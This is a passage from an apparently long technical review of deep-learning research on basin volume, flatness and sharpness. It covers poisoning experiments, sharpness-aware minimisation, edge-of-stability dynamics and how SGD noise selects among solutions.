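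Many networks also never fit all of their training data. The guess-and-check method samples solutions with zero training error, which in these cases may not exist or may be irrelevant. One can instead accept networks below a higher loss threshold, as Yang and colleagues did, but their results and those of Peleg and Hein suggest that the choice of which solutions to count can affect which method performs better.

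Most of these experiments also compare only test performance, which cannot identify the algorithm a network has learned. Mingard and colleagues came closest to comparing behaviour directly, but only on 100 images at a time. Sampling can show that some small networks generalise without gradient descent, and that gradient descent greatly improves generalisation in others. To learn why a particular large model computes what it does, researchers have to start from the trained weights and examine the region around them.

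## Basin sizes of trained networks and how well they generalise

If larger basins hold better solutions, networks in larger basins should do better on new data than other networks that fit the same training data. Researchers have tested this by training networks in different ways and comparing each network's basin size with its test performance. The result depends heavily on which networks they compare.

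### Networks trained to fail

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that fits its training data perfectly and fails on everything else, so Huang and colleagues made such networks on purpose by rewarding wrong answers on extra examples, a method called poisoning. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t} -\log p_\theta(x,y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} -\log\big[1-p_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

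where *D*_t is the training set, *D*_p is the poison set, and *p*_θ(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label *y* of example *x*. The poison factor β sets how much the poison set counts. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero, which means that it fits the training set but answers mostly wrongly elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to the path of ordinary training. They trained a network on the swiss roll, a task with points on two interleaved spirals, saved the weights after every tenth pass through the data, and started poisoned training from each saved point. This produced nearby networks with almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53% (chance is 50%), while the ordinary run ended at 98.5%. Distance therefore doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids bad solutions.

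Basin size could instead explain how well the networks generalise. By varying β, the researchers produced networks with a range of test accuracies, and the logarithm of the basin volume was lower in networks with lower accuracy, both on the swiss roll and on the house-number photographs. In the poisoned networks, many training points lay in small isolated regions or thin strips of the correct class, where a slight change in the weights would misclassify them. Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Poisoned examples amounting to about 3% of the training set were enough to make the basins noticeably smaller, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10.

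A poisoned network has to fit more examples than a clean one, and the extra constraints alone could shrink its basin. Fan and colleagues found that small amounts of wrongly labelled data shrank basins much more than the same amounts of correctly labelled data, so the number of examples isn't the whole explanation. But poisoning experiments compare good networks with networks that had to fit arbitrary labels, so they provide little evidence about whether volume can rank the networks that ordinary training produces, which usually differ by only a few points of accuracy.

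Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when the good solution has a small basin. They arranged red and blue points in rings that a circular boundary could separate. With a wide gap between the rings, training consistently found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, the circle still separated the classes, but it passed close to many points, so small weight changes would cause errors. Training then found irregular boundaries that picked out individual red points and kept away from the more numerous blue ones.

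This is closer to a causal test than poisoning is, because the simple solution remained available but training did not find it. The effect is not universal. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used a similar task with two circles of points and trained 100 networks at each of ten spacings between the circles. The solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed, but every network still generalised perfectly.

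### Local volume over training

Scherlis and Belrose also tested poisoning on a larger network, a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the unpoisoned network when they measured it on 1,024 held-out images. The same was true with clean training images, on which the two networks behave almost identically. The method could therefore detect a problem in the poisoned network without the poison set.

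For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger local volume, even though its loss on new images was worse. Its volume dropped below the clean network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on the validation and poison images diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term at first just slows learning, and that the network overfits only later. Local volume thus reflects how much a network has learned as well as how well it generalises, so comparing two networks at different stages of learning mixes the two effects.

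Local volume also shrinks as a language model trains. For Pythia 31M, it dropped rapidly early in training and then declined smoothly, with or without preconditioning. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted this because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. Curvature shows a similar pattern in a larger model. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that sharpness rises during the training of a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a measure that needs fewer than ten forward passes.

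A language model normally gets better at predicting new text over the same period, so the smaller region in this comparison belongs to the better model. Volume therefore cannot be used to measure generalisation across a training run. This does not contradict the volume hypothesis, which compares solutions with similarly low training loss, because an early checkpoint has not yet reached a loss that low.

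### Solutions found with more data

Fan and colleagues studied the effect of adding correctly labelled examples to the training set, whereas poisoning adds wrongly labelled ones. They trained network A on 60 handwritten digits and network B on all 60,000 MNIST training images, including those 60. Both networks fit the 60 images, but B classified 97.7% of test images correctly and A only 67.5%. Yet when they measured the basin around each network using the loss on the 60 images alone, A's was far larger.

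The result was the same on CIFAR-10 and modular arithmetic, but less clear on the swiss roll. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random steps away from networks like A generally went further before the loss crossed the threshold than any random step away from networks like B, so the ranking did not depend on a few unusual directions. The result also held for convolutional networks, for training with SGD, and for a stricter loss threshold. The random steps could still have missed rare directions in which the basin around B extends much further.

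This supports a preference for volume, because training on 60 images could end at B, which fits them perfectly, but always ends at something like A, in a larger basin. When more images arrive, A no longer fits them and its basin disappears, while B's remains. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and the house numbers, networks trained on a dataset of a given size were in larger basins than networks trained on more data, when both were measured by the loss on the smaller dataset, so volume correctly predicted which kind of solution training would find. The same measurements contradict the flat minima hypothesis, because the solution in the smaller basin generalises better.

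The evidence that training prefers larger basins is weaker than it looks. B contains information from 59,940 images that A was not trained on, and no learner could be expected to recover all of that from 60 examples. Training on 60 images would therefore miss B even if basin size had no influence on training. The volume measurements are a check on the hypothesis because they could have come out the other way, but they do not show that volume kept training away from B.

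The case against flatness is also limited, because the argument from description length compares encodings of the same data, and B encodes a thousand times as much data as A. Fan and colleagues have therefore refuted the unrestricted claim that flatter solutions generalise better, but not the narrower claim that flatter solutions are better among those that training finds from the same data.

Their own experiments give some support to the narrower claim. With the training set fixed, smaller batches led to larger basins and better test accuracy on MNIST. Across 50 runs that differed only in their random starting weights, the relation between basin size and test accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data. They suggest that flatness matters most when the dataset is large enough to represent the task but small enough that test accuracy still varies.

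### How volume changes with dataset size

When Fan and colleagues trained on more data, the new solution's basin, measured on its own training set, was usually smaller. A single network's basin also almost always shrank when they measured it on a larger dataset. One of the rare exceptions was a network trained on unequal numbers of images per class. Its basin grew as they enlarged a small balanced dataset into the unequal one it had trained on. On the image tasks, the shrinkage roughly followed a power law over a thousandfold range of dataset sizes:

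$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha}, \qquad \log V \approx N \log r_{\max}$$

where *D* is the number of training examples, *r*_max is the longest distance to the basin's edge among the sampled directions, and *N* is the number of parameters. The third column of the table converts each exponent into the factor by which *r*_max changes when the dataset grows a thousandfold.

| Images and network | α | Change in *r*_max | Test accuracy with 0.1% and 100% of the data |
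|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | × 0.28 | 67.5%, 97.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained with SGD | −0.14 | × 0.37 | 68.1%, 97.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | × 0.55 | 70.5%, 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | × 0.10 | 19.7%, 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | × 0.20 | 23.0%, 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | × 0.08 | 63.9%, 88.2% |

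The first network in the table has about 235,000 parameters, so shrinking *r*_max to 28% of its length reduces the volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude.

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the convolutional network generalised better and its basins shrank less. Fan and colleagues suggest that when a network suits the task, its loss on a few examples already resembles its loss on many, so new data change the landscape less. The exponents depend on the measurement method. For the first network, α is −0.18 with a loss threshold of 0.1 and −0.26 with a threshold of 0.01. Measuring without scaling the directions to the weights gives −0.09. The regularity is interesting, but the values of α have no clear meaning yet.

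The swiss roll and modular arithmetic, the two tasks where training sometimes ended in the smaller basin, did not follow a power law. The reversals appeared only with enough training data, where better networks had larger basins, as the flat minima hypothesis predicts. But runs with different random seeds varied about as much as networks trained on different amounts of data, and on the swiss roll the choice of loss threshold could reverse the ranking. These exceptions are too uncertain to be strong evidence against either hypothesis.

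Grokking gives a clearer counterexample to the flat minima hypothesis. Fan and colleagues trained a small network on modular arithmetic for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500. Test accuracy rose greatly, though the training loss barely changed. The basin volume fell steadily, even during the long period when accuracy was flat. On MNIST, much longer training hardly changed either the volume or the accuracy, so training time alone doesn't shrink basins this much. Fan and colleagues argue that training finds the memorising solution first because its basin is larger. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why training then moves to a smaller region.

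### Correlations across ordinary networks

The earliest modern evidence that flatter solutions generalise better comes from experiments on batch size. Keskar and colleagues found in 2017 that training with large batches gave sharper solutions and worse test accuracy. However, batch size also changes how noisy training is and how many steps it takes. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* cites later work in which adjusting the learning rate compensated for the effect of batch size. The original result therefore does not show whether sharpness caused the lower accuracy.

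Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and tested more than 40 measures that might predict generalisation. Measures based on sharpness had the highest correlations with generalisation, according to the summary in *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025).

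A measure can correlate well with generalisation on average and still fail consistently in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from that comparison in individual settings, such as when only one training choice varied. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. If sharpness directly caused poor generalisation, its relation to test error should not reverse depending on which training setting varies.

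*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, which found that a function's probability under random weights predicts generalisation better than flatness does, also tested how the choice of optimiser affects both predictors. It varied the quality of the networks by adding wrongly labelled examples to training sets of 500 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With SGD, flatter networks tended to generalise better, though with much scatter. Using Adam, or a version of SGD designed to seek flat regions, could remove this correlation while hardly changing the test accuracy, but probability still correlated with test error.

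In one run, the network first fitted all its training data after 140 passes. Over the next several hundred passes, it also became steadily flatter, although its predictions and their probability stayed the same. Its outputs were growing more confident, which lowers both the loss and its curvature. With two classes, raising the gap between the correct and incorrect outputs from 5 to 10 reduces the loss's curvature with respect to that gap by a factor of about 150, without changing the answer. Two networks can therefore differ in sharpness just because one trained for longer.

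In one experiment, rescaling the weights partway through training made sharpness jump. Further training quickly brought it back down, and the network returned to nearly the same function as before. This suggests that training does not normally reach the extreme rescaled solutions that the classic objection to sharpness relies on. The objection may therefore matter less for comparing networks trained with SGD than for defining flatness.

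The comparison between probability and flatness somewhat unfairly favours probability, because flatness uses only the training set. A function here means a list of predictions on the training and test images together, so computing its probability also requires the test images, though not their labels. The Gaussian process that estimates the probability is itself a fairly accurate classifier, so it gives low probability to a list with many wrong predictions. Probability is therefore closely linked to test error partly because it measures agreement with a second good model.

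### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Most of this evidence came from small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied larger models, mainly transformers. They used adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change in proportion to its size, so rescaling layers does not affect the measure. They also computed a version that normalises the network's outputs, which removes the effect of increasingly confident predictions.

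Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, sharpness had either almost no correlation with test error or a negative one, in which case the flattest models tended to have the highest test error.

They found a likely reason why sharpness can correlate with test error either positively or negatively. They studied 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Higher learning rates gave flatter solutions but did more damage to the useful features from pretraining, and the flatter versions did worse on unusual images such as sketches. When a network trains from scratch, a high learning rate often helps. Higher learning rates give flatter solutions in both cases, so sharpness correlates positively with test error where high learning rates help and negatively where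 they hurt.

The study fine-tuned 50 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed, so learning rate was not a confound. The models performed almost equally on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences designed to expose shortcuts, with error rates on one set ranging from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* had used shared basins to group similar language models by strategy. A solution's sharpness thus seems much less informative about its strategy than the basin it is in.

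To check whether model size or incomplete training explained the failures, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter ones generalised better. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation.

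They also argue that the right measure of sharpness depends on the dataset. They illustrate this with a linear model whose *i*th coefficient is the product of two weights, β*ᵢ* = *uᵢvᵢ*. With suitable scaling and inputs, average sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |β*ᵢ*|, and worst-case sharpness to the largest |β*ᵢ*|. Suppose two solutions fit the same data, one with coefficients (3, 0, 0) and the other with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Ignoring constant factors, average sharpness is 3 for the first and 4.5 for the second, while worst-case sharpness is 3 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the two measures disagree about which solution is flatter. Average sharpness better predicts generalisation if the true rule uses few inputs, and worst-case sharpness does if the rule uses many inputs about equally.

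### Sharper networks that generalise better

In a more recent large comparison, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network and a transformer on three image datasets, with and without weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero), data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM, which is designed to find flat solutions). For each of ten seeds, all versions shared the same starting weights and order of examples, so different starting points cannot explain differences between them.

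On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks with no such additions were the flattest and were usually among the least accurate. The table shows results for ResNet-18, one of the convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10. The Fisher-Rao norm depends on how fast the loss changes when all the weights grow together. Relative Flatness combines the curvature in the last layer with the size of that layer's weights and, despite its name, is higher for sharper solutions. The training accuracies are the test accuracies plus the reported gaps between training and test accuracy.

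| Training method | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a harder task may need a sharper solution. Their experiment with the two circles supports this, since the sharper networks made no errors.

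However, the largest differences in the table probably have a simpler cause. Networks trained with augmentation fit the original training images less completely, and both measures fall towards zero as the probability a network gives each correct training label approaches 1. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the augmented network was sharper mostly because it had reached only about 71% training accuracy. Its Fisher-Rao norm was more than 50 times that of the network with no additions, yet its test accuracy was only half a point higher.

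The comparison between SAM and ordinary training is fairer, because both reached about 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. SAM's solutions were two to three times as sharp and 7.4 percentage points more accurate on test data. The training losses could still differ despite the similar training accuracy.

The pattern within groups differed from the pattern between them. Among networks trained with no additions, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, but networks trained with both augmentation and SAM showed no relation. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe this as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups removes or reverses a trend found within them. It may also explain much of the disagreement in the field, because studies that vary batch size or seed within one training recipe tend to find that flatness predicts generalisation, while studies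 that mix recipes tend not to.

An appendix to their study extends the main finding to language data, but evidence on large language models is thin. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* reports that researchers have barely examined the link between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. Computing the exact sharpness of a model with billions of parameters is infeasible. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) instead uses a proxy based on perturbing the weights, which closely tracked the exact sharpness throughout the training of a model with 14 million parameters. Better measurement may make a large comparison possible, but it will not remove the confounds that affect image models.

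### Sharpness-aware training

Correlations cannot show what would happen if one made a network flatter and changed nothing else. SAM comes closest to an experiment of this kind. At each step, it computes the gradient *g* on a batch of examples and moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, by

$$\Delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Sharpness-aware minimization first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction of the gradient, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes a new gradient there, returns to the original weights and takes a normal training step using the new gradient. The aim is to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights, so that training ends where nearby weights also have low loss.

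Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) often improves test accuracy, which many researchers take as evidence that flatness helps. Fan and colleagues found that it produced larger basins and modestly higher accuracy than ordinary training on the same data. But in Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, it usually improved accuracy while making solutions sharper by their measures. SAM's benefits therefore do not depend on lowering every measure of sharpness, and because they appear whether sharpness rises or falls, they are poor evidence that lower sharpness causes them.

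Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, tried to find out which part of SAM matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Late in training, validation accuracy averaged 80.5% with SAM and 76.7% with SGD. When they replaced SAM's uphill step with a step of the same length in a random direction, accuracy was 76.5%, so the advantage disappeared. This doesn't rule out flatness as an explanation, because a random step of that length raises the loss much less than an uphill one.

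Han and colleagues penalised curvature directly, through the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which improved on SGD but did much worse than SAM. A direct penalty should have done about as well as SAM if flatness were the whole explanation. But they applied the penalties only to the network's final layer, so flattening the whole network might have achieved more.

Adding random noise of a well-chosen size to all the weights before computing each gradient almost matched SAM, with 80.1% test accuracy. However, training accuracy fell to 95.7% with the noise, while SAM's stayed at almost 100%. Han and colleagues conclude that an important part of SAM's mechanism remains unexplained. Their experiments cover one network and one dataset, but they show that methods with similar test accuracy can have quite different effects on training.

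SAM could improve generalisation through other effects, with flatness as a side effect. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites an argument that SAM leads networks to learn low-rank features, which vary in fewer independent ways. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Baek and colleagues, who linked SAM's resistance to wrong labels with its effect on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs.

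An algorithm that finds flat minima can still generalise worse. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves this for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one. Using gradient descent to minimise the highest loss near the current parameters leads to a flat minimum, but on some problems that minimum generalises worse than the one ordinary gradient descent finds. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can end at a minimum that is not flat, and can also generalise worse. These theorems rule out a general law that seeking flatness improves generalisation, but they do not show how often it fails to do so in neural networks, which are not convex.

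Rescaling a network's weights is the only way to change its curvature without changing its behaviour, so test accuracy stays the same. Measures that ignore rescaling can't be tested as cleanly, because changing them means changing what the network computes. The best evidence that flatness matters causally may be a 2025 experiment on grokking by another group that included Han and Kamp. As Mason-Williams and colleagues describe it, preventing Relative Flatness from improving during training kept networks from getting past memorisation. Fan and colleagues found that basin volume shrinks during grokking, so if both results are right, a network can become flatter in its last layer while its basin as a whole gets smaller.

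## How gradient noise and step size choose among solutions

Basin size can explain what a network learns only if training favours large basins. Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent borrowed from physics, does favour them. Each step moves the weights downhill and then adds random noise of equal strength in every direction. If the process runs long enough, the probability density of finding the weights at θ settles to

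$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/T}$$

where the temperature *T* grows with the strength of the noise. Apart from the temperature and the prior, this is the density in the strong version of the volume hypothesis, in which volume decides between regions of equal loss. SGD is noisy too, and early theory treated it as a form of Langevin dynamics.

### From Langevin dynamics to SGD

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018) conjectured in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* that SGD concentrates on minima of large volume, as Langevin dynamics does. They simulated Langevin dynamics on a landscape with two equally deep minima, one twice as wide as the other in each dimension. The simulated dynamics settled in the wider minimum more often as the number of dimensions increased from one to five. The wider minimum has 2 times the volume of the narrower one in one dimension and 32 times in five.

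Zhang and colleagues had weaker evidence that SGD behaves the same way. The components of the batch gradients had roughly Gaussian distributions, and adding uniform noise to SGD hardly changed training. But Gaussian noise can be much stronger in some directions than in others, and two methods can reach similar accuracy with different solutions. They also found that networks trained on correct MNIST labels could move an average of 45.4 units in a random direction before the loss changed by 0.05, compared with 6.9 units for networks trained on random labels. The two sets of networks solved different problems, so the comparison can't show which of several solutions to one problem SGD tends to find.

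Langevin dynamics differs from real training in two ways, the first of which is how long it has to run. Scherlis and Belrose accept that a practical form of Langevin dynamics samples by volume in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. To sample in proportion to volume, the weights have to cross between basins many times, and the wait for a crossing grows roughly as e^(barrier/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A barrier ten times the temperature multiplies the wait by about 22,000, and one fifty times the temperature by about 5 × 10^21. Where a shorter run ends up depends on its starting point and on which barriers were low, as well as on volume.

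The second gap is that SGD's noise is not uniform. Scherlis and Belrose argue against the strong volume hypothesis using a bowl-shaped loss, which also illustrates how much this matters. The starting points have a spread of 1 in every direction. In a direction with curvature *h*, gradient descent with very small steps and no noise leaves a spread of e^(−*ht*) after time *t*, whereas Langevin dynamics ends with a spread of √(*T*/*h*). With curvatures of 1 and 4, Langevin dynamics leaves the outcomes twice as spread out in the shallow direction as in the steep one. Gradient descent leaves them about 400 times as spread out at *t* = 2, and the ratio keeps growing, so the outcomes do not fill the low-loss region evenly.

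Adding SGD's own noise does not restore the match. In a bowl, the squared spread of the weights in each direction settles at the noise strength divided by the curvature. Under a common approximation, the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature there, so the curvature cancels and the spread is the same in every direction. The weights then move around within a ball, although the low-loss region around them is long and thin.

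This calculation covers only where the weights lie inside one basin. SGD might still end up in larger basins more often, and the weaker version of the volume hypothesis requires only that. But the formula for Langevin dynamics no longer gives a reason to expect this, so any argument for it must rest on how SGD moves.

### Steps too large for sharp regions

On the loss ½*h*θ², which has curvature *h*, a gradient step of size η replaces θ with (1 − η*h*)θ. If *h* exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent therefore can't settle in a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 200, though it could with smaller steps.

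Networks tend to train at this limit. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, sharpness (here the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) rises to about 2/η and hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 that training does not diverge because, as the weights swing more widely along the most sharply curved direction, the loss's changing curvature pushes them towards flatter regions.

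With small batches, sharpness levels off below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the size of the gap from two balances. Let *x* be the displacement along the steepest direction. Ordinary descent raises sharpness at a rate α, and the swings lower it at a rate ½β*x*², so sharpness is steady when the average of *x*² is 2α/β. Gradient noise with variance σ² along the same direction keeps enlarging the swings. They can stay at that size only if sharpness is low enough for them to shrink between kicks, which requires a gap of

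$$\frac{2}{\eta} - \text{sharpness} \approx \frac{\eta\beta\sigma^2}{4\alpha}$$

The variance σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the gap should be too.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness of a fully connected network levelled off at 207.8 with full batches and 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the figures were 202 and 131. In the fully connected network, the gap between full-batch and mini-batch sharpness shrank slightly faster than predicted as batch size grew, in proportion to batch size to the power −1.27 instead of −1. The formula predicts this trend better than it predicts the absolute size of the gap, which is sensitive to how one measures α.

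Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, greatly changes the curvature limit. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient levels off at 2(1 − *m*)/η for small batches and 2(1 + *m*)/η for large ones, where *m* is the momentum setting and η is the step size. With *m* = 0.9 and η = 0.01, these levels are 20 and 380.

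Step size can decide which solution gradient descent reaches, even among solutions that compute the same function. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024) gives a two-weight example with the loss (*w*₁*w*₂)², starting from *w*₁ = −0.1 and *w*₂ = 10. The curvature along *w*₁ is 2*w*₂², or 200, so the limit for a stable step size is 0.01. With a step size of 0.001, *w*₁ shrinks to zero and *w*₂ stays near 10. With 0.011, *w*₁ swings back and forth by growing amounts, and each swing reduces *w*₂. Once *w*₂ is below about 9.5, the swings die away. Both runs end with a product of zero, but the second ends where the curvature is lower.

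In image classifiers, Wang and Roberts found that larger steps improved generalisation only when they exceeded the stability limit, and that the benefit of large early steps lasted after the step size decreased. They also found that the steepest directions rotate during unstable periods. In some cases, the amount of rotation predicted generalisation better than sharpness did, so they doubt that sharpness is a reliable measure.

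Stability depends on the curvature in a basin's steepest direction, whereas volume depends on the curvature in every direction. For example, one basin might have a curvature of 250 in one direction and almost none in the other 999, while another has a curvature of 150 in all 1,000. The first has a far larger volume, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 can settle only in the second. Large steps therefore favour large basins only to the extent that basins with low maximum curvature also tend to be large.

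### Hops between valleys

Noise can also favour flat regions when every region is stable. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with SGD. At many points during training, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without batch noise, each copy descended into the valley where it started, so its endpoint identified that valley.

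Copies that stopped using SGD early ended in sharper valleys with higher test loss than copies that stopped later. Yang and colleagues also compared which test images the final networks misclassified. Copies that stopped early could make very different mistakes, but all copies that stopped after a certain time made nearly the same ones. Yang and colleagues call this the freezing time and interpret it as the point at which SGD stops moving between valleys. In most settings, it came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

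They then varied the step size from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. Larger steps and smaller batches strengthen the noise. Stronger noise delayed freezing, with time measured as the number of steps times the step size, and led to flatter final solutions. Test accuracy varied only slightly.

They explain the preference with a model of two equally deep valleys in which the noise is proportional to the curvature. The flatter valley then has a lower effective temperature, so it is harder to leave. Suppose it has a quarter of the sharp valley's curvature, and the barrier between them is twice the sharp valley's temperature. The barrier is then eight times the flat valley's temperature, which makes escape from the flat valley rarer by a factor of about e⁶, or 400, ignoring smaller factors. Under uniform noise, Langevin dynamics would favour the flat valley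 by only two to one, the ratio of the widths. Yang and colleagues put this ratio at four to one, based on estimated escape times. In this model, SGD favours the larger valley by much more than the ratio of the valleys' volumes.

At any given point in training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat valley, because it makes the barrier between the valleys easier to cross in both directions. But it also keeps the network moving between valleys until later in training, when they differ more in how hard they are to escape. In the model, this second effect is larger, so the network ends in the flat valley more often when the noise is stronger.

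The evidence that SGD hops between valleys is indirect. Two endpoints with different errors need not have a barrier between them. Copies that left SGD later had also trained under it for longer, which may flatten a solution without moving it to another valley. Flatness kept rising after the noise was removed, partly through rescaling that changes curvature without changing the function. Yang and colleagues argue that this affected all copies similarly. Their main tests used one small network and dataset, with additional results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

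### The entropic loss

SGD can also choose between solutions that have exactly the same loss and no barrier between them. This preference arises because its steps have a finite length. The gradient changes along the way, but a step uses only its value at the start. Compared with a path of infinitely small steps, a step of size η from a point with gradient *g* and Hessian *H* leaves out a correction of ½η²*Hg*. Adding (η/4)‖∇*L*‖² to the loss compensates for this, so that a smooth path on the altered loss follows the real steps closely. Making the same change for every batch and averaging gives the entropic loss:

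$$F(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\,\lVert\nabla \ell_B(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where ℓ_B is the loss on a random batch. At a minimum of *L* the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual batches usually are not, because some examples pull one way and some the other. The second term measures how strongly they pull.

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this to networks that learn to copy their input. The simplest one multiplies a number *x* by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂. The labels are *y* = *x* + ε, where ε is random noise, and both *x* and ε have mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)² + 1, which is lowest on the curve *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, where every point gives the same function, *f*(*x*) = *x*.

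On the curve, the error on each example is just its noise ε. The gradient for one example therefore has the components −2ε*w*₂*x* and −2ε*w*₁*x*, and its average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2 = 4\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) = 4\left(w_1^2 + \frac{1}{w_1^2}\right)$$

This has its lowest value, 8, at *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₁ = −1, and rises to 17 at *w*₁ = 2 and about 400 at *w*₁ = 10. When Arditi and colleagues ran SGD with batches of one example, the weights quickly reached the curve, then drifted slowly along it until they settled at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they started. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise would have stopped at the first point it reached on the curve.

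Volume cannot explain this choice. The low-loss band around the curve has the same area between *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₁ = 2 as between *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₁ = 20, so Langevin dynamics would favour neither stretch. But the chosen points are the flattest on each branch of the curve, because the Hessian's trace is also proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂².

### Predictions for larger networks

With several inputs and outputs, *w*₁ and *w*₂ become matrices. The first layer can stretch its input by a factor *a* in some direction if the second layer shrinks it by the same factor. If the label noise in that direction has variance λ, and the average variance over all directions is 1, the direction contributes *a*² + λ/*a*² to the noise term, up to a constant factor. This contribution is smallest when *a*⁴ = λ, so a direction with 16 times the noise variance of another should be stretched twice as much.

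Arditi and colleagues derived predictions for several variants. The layers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so a layer whose trainable weights are all zero outputs its input unchanged.

| Network and training | Predicted solution |
|---|---|
| Two layers, equal noise | The first layer rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, and the second undoes this |
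| Two layers, equal noise, weight decay | Both layers pass their input through unchanged |
| Two layers, unequal noise | The first layer stretches each direction by λ^(1/4) |
| Two layers, unequal noise, weight decay | The stretches move closer to 1 but do not reach it |
| Three layers, unequal noise | The first and last layers have unequal stretches, and the middle layer stretches all directions equally |
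| Two layers, each trainable matrix written as a product of two | The trainable weights shrink to zero, even without weight decay |

In experiments with 16 inputs and outputs, SGD's results were close to all of these predictions. The last row is the most surprising, because writing a matrix as a product of two doesn't change the set of possible functions. But each matrix appears in the other's gradient, so the gradient noise disappears when both are zero. The trainable parts of networks with ReLU layers collapsed in a similar way.

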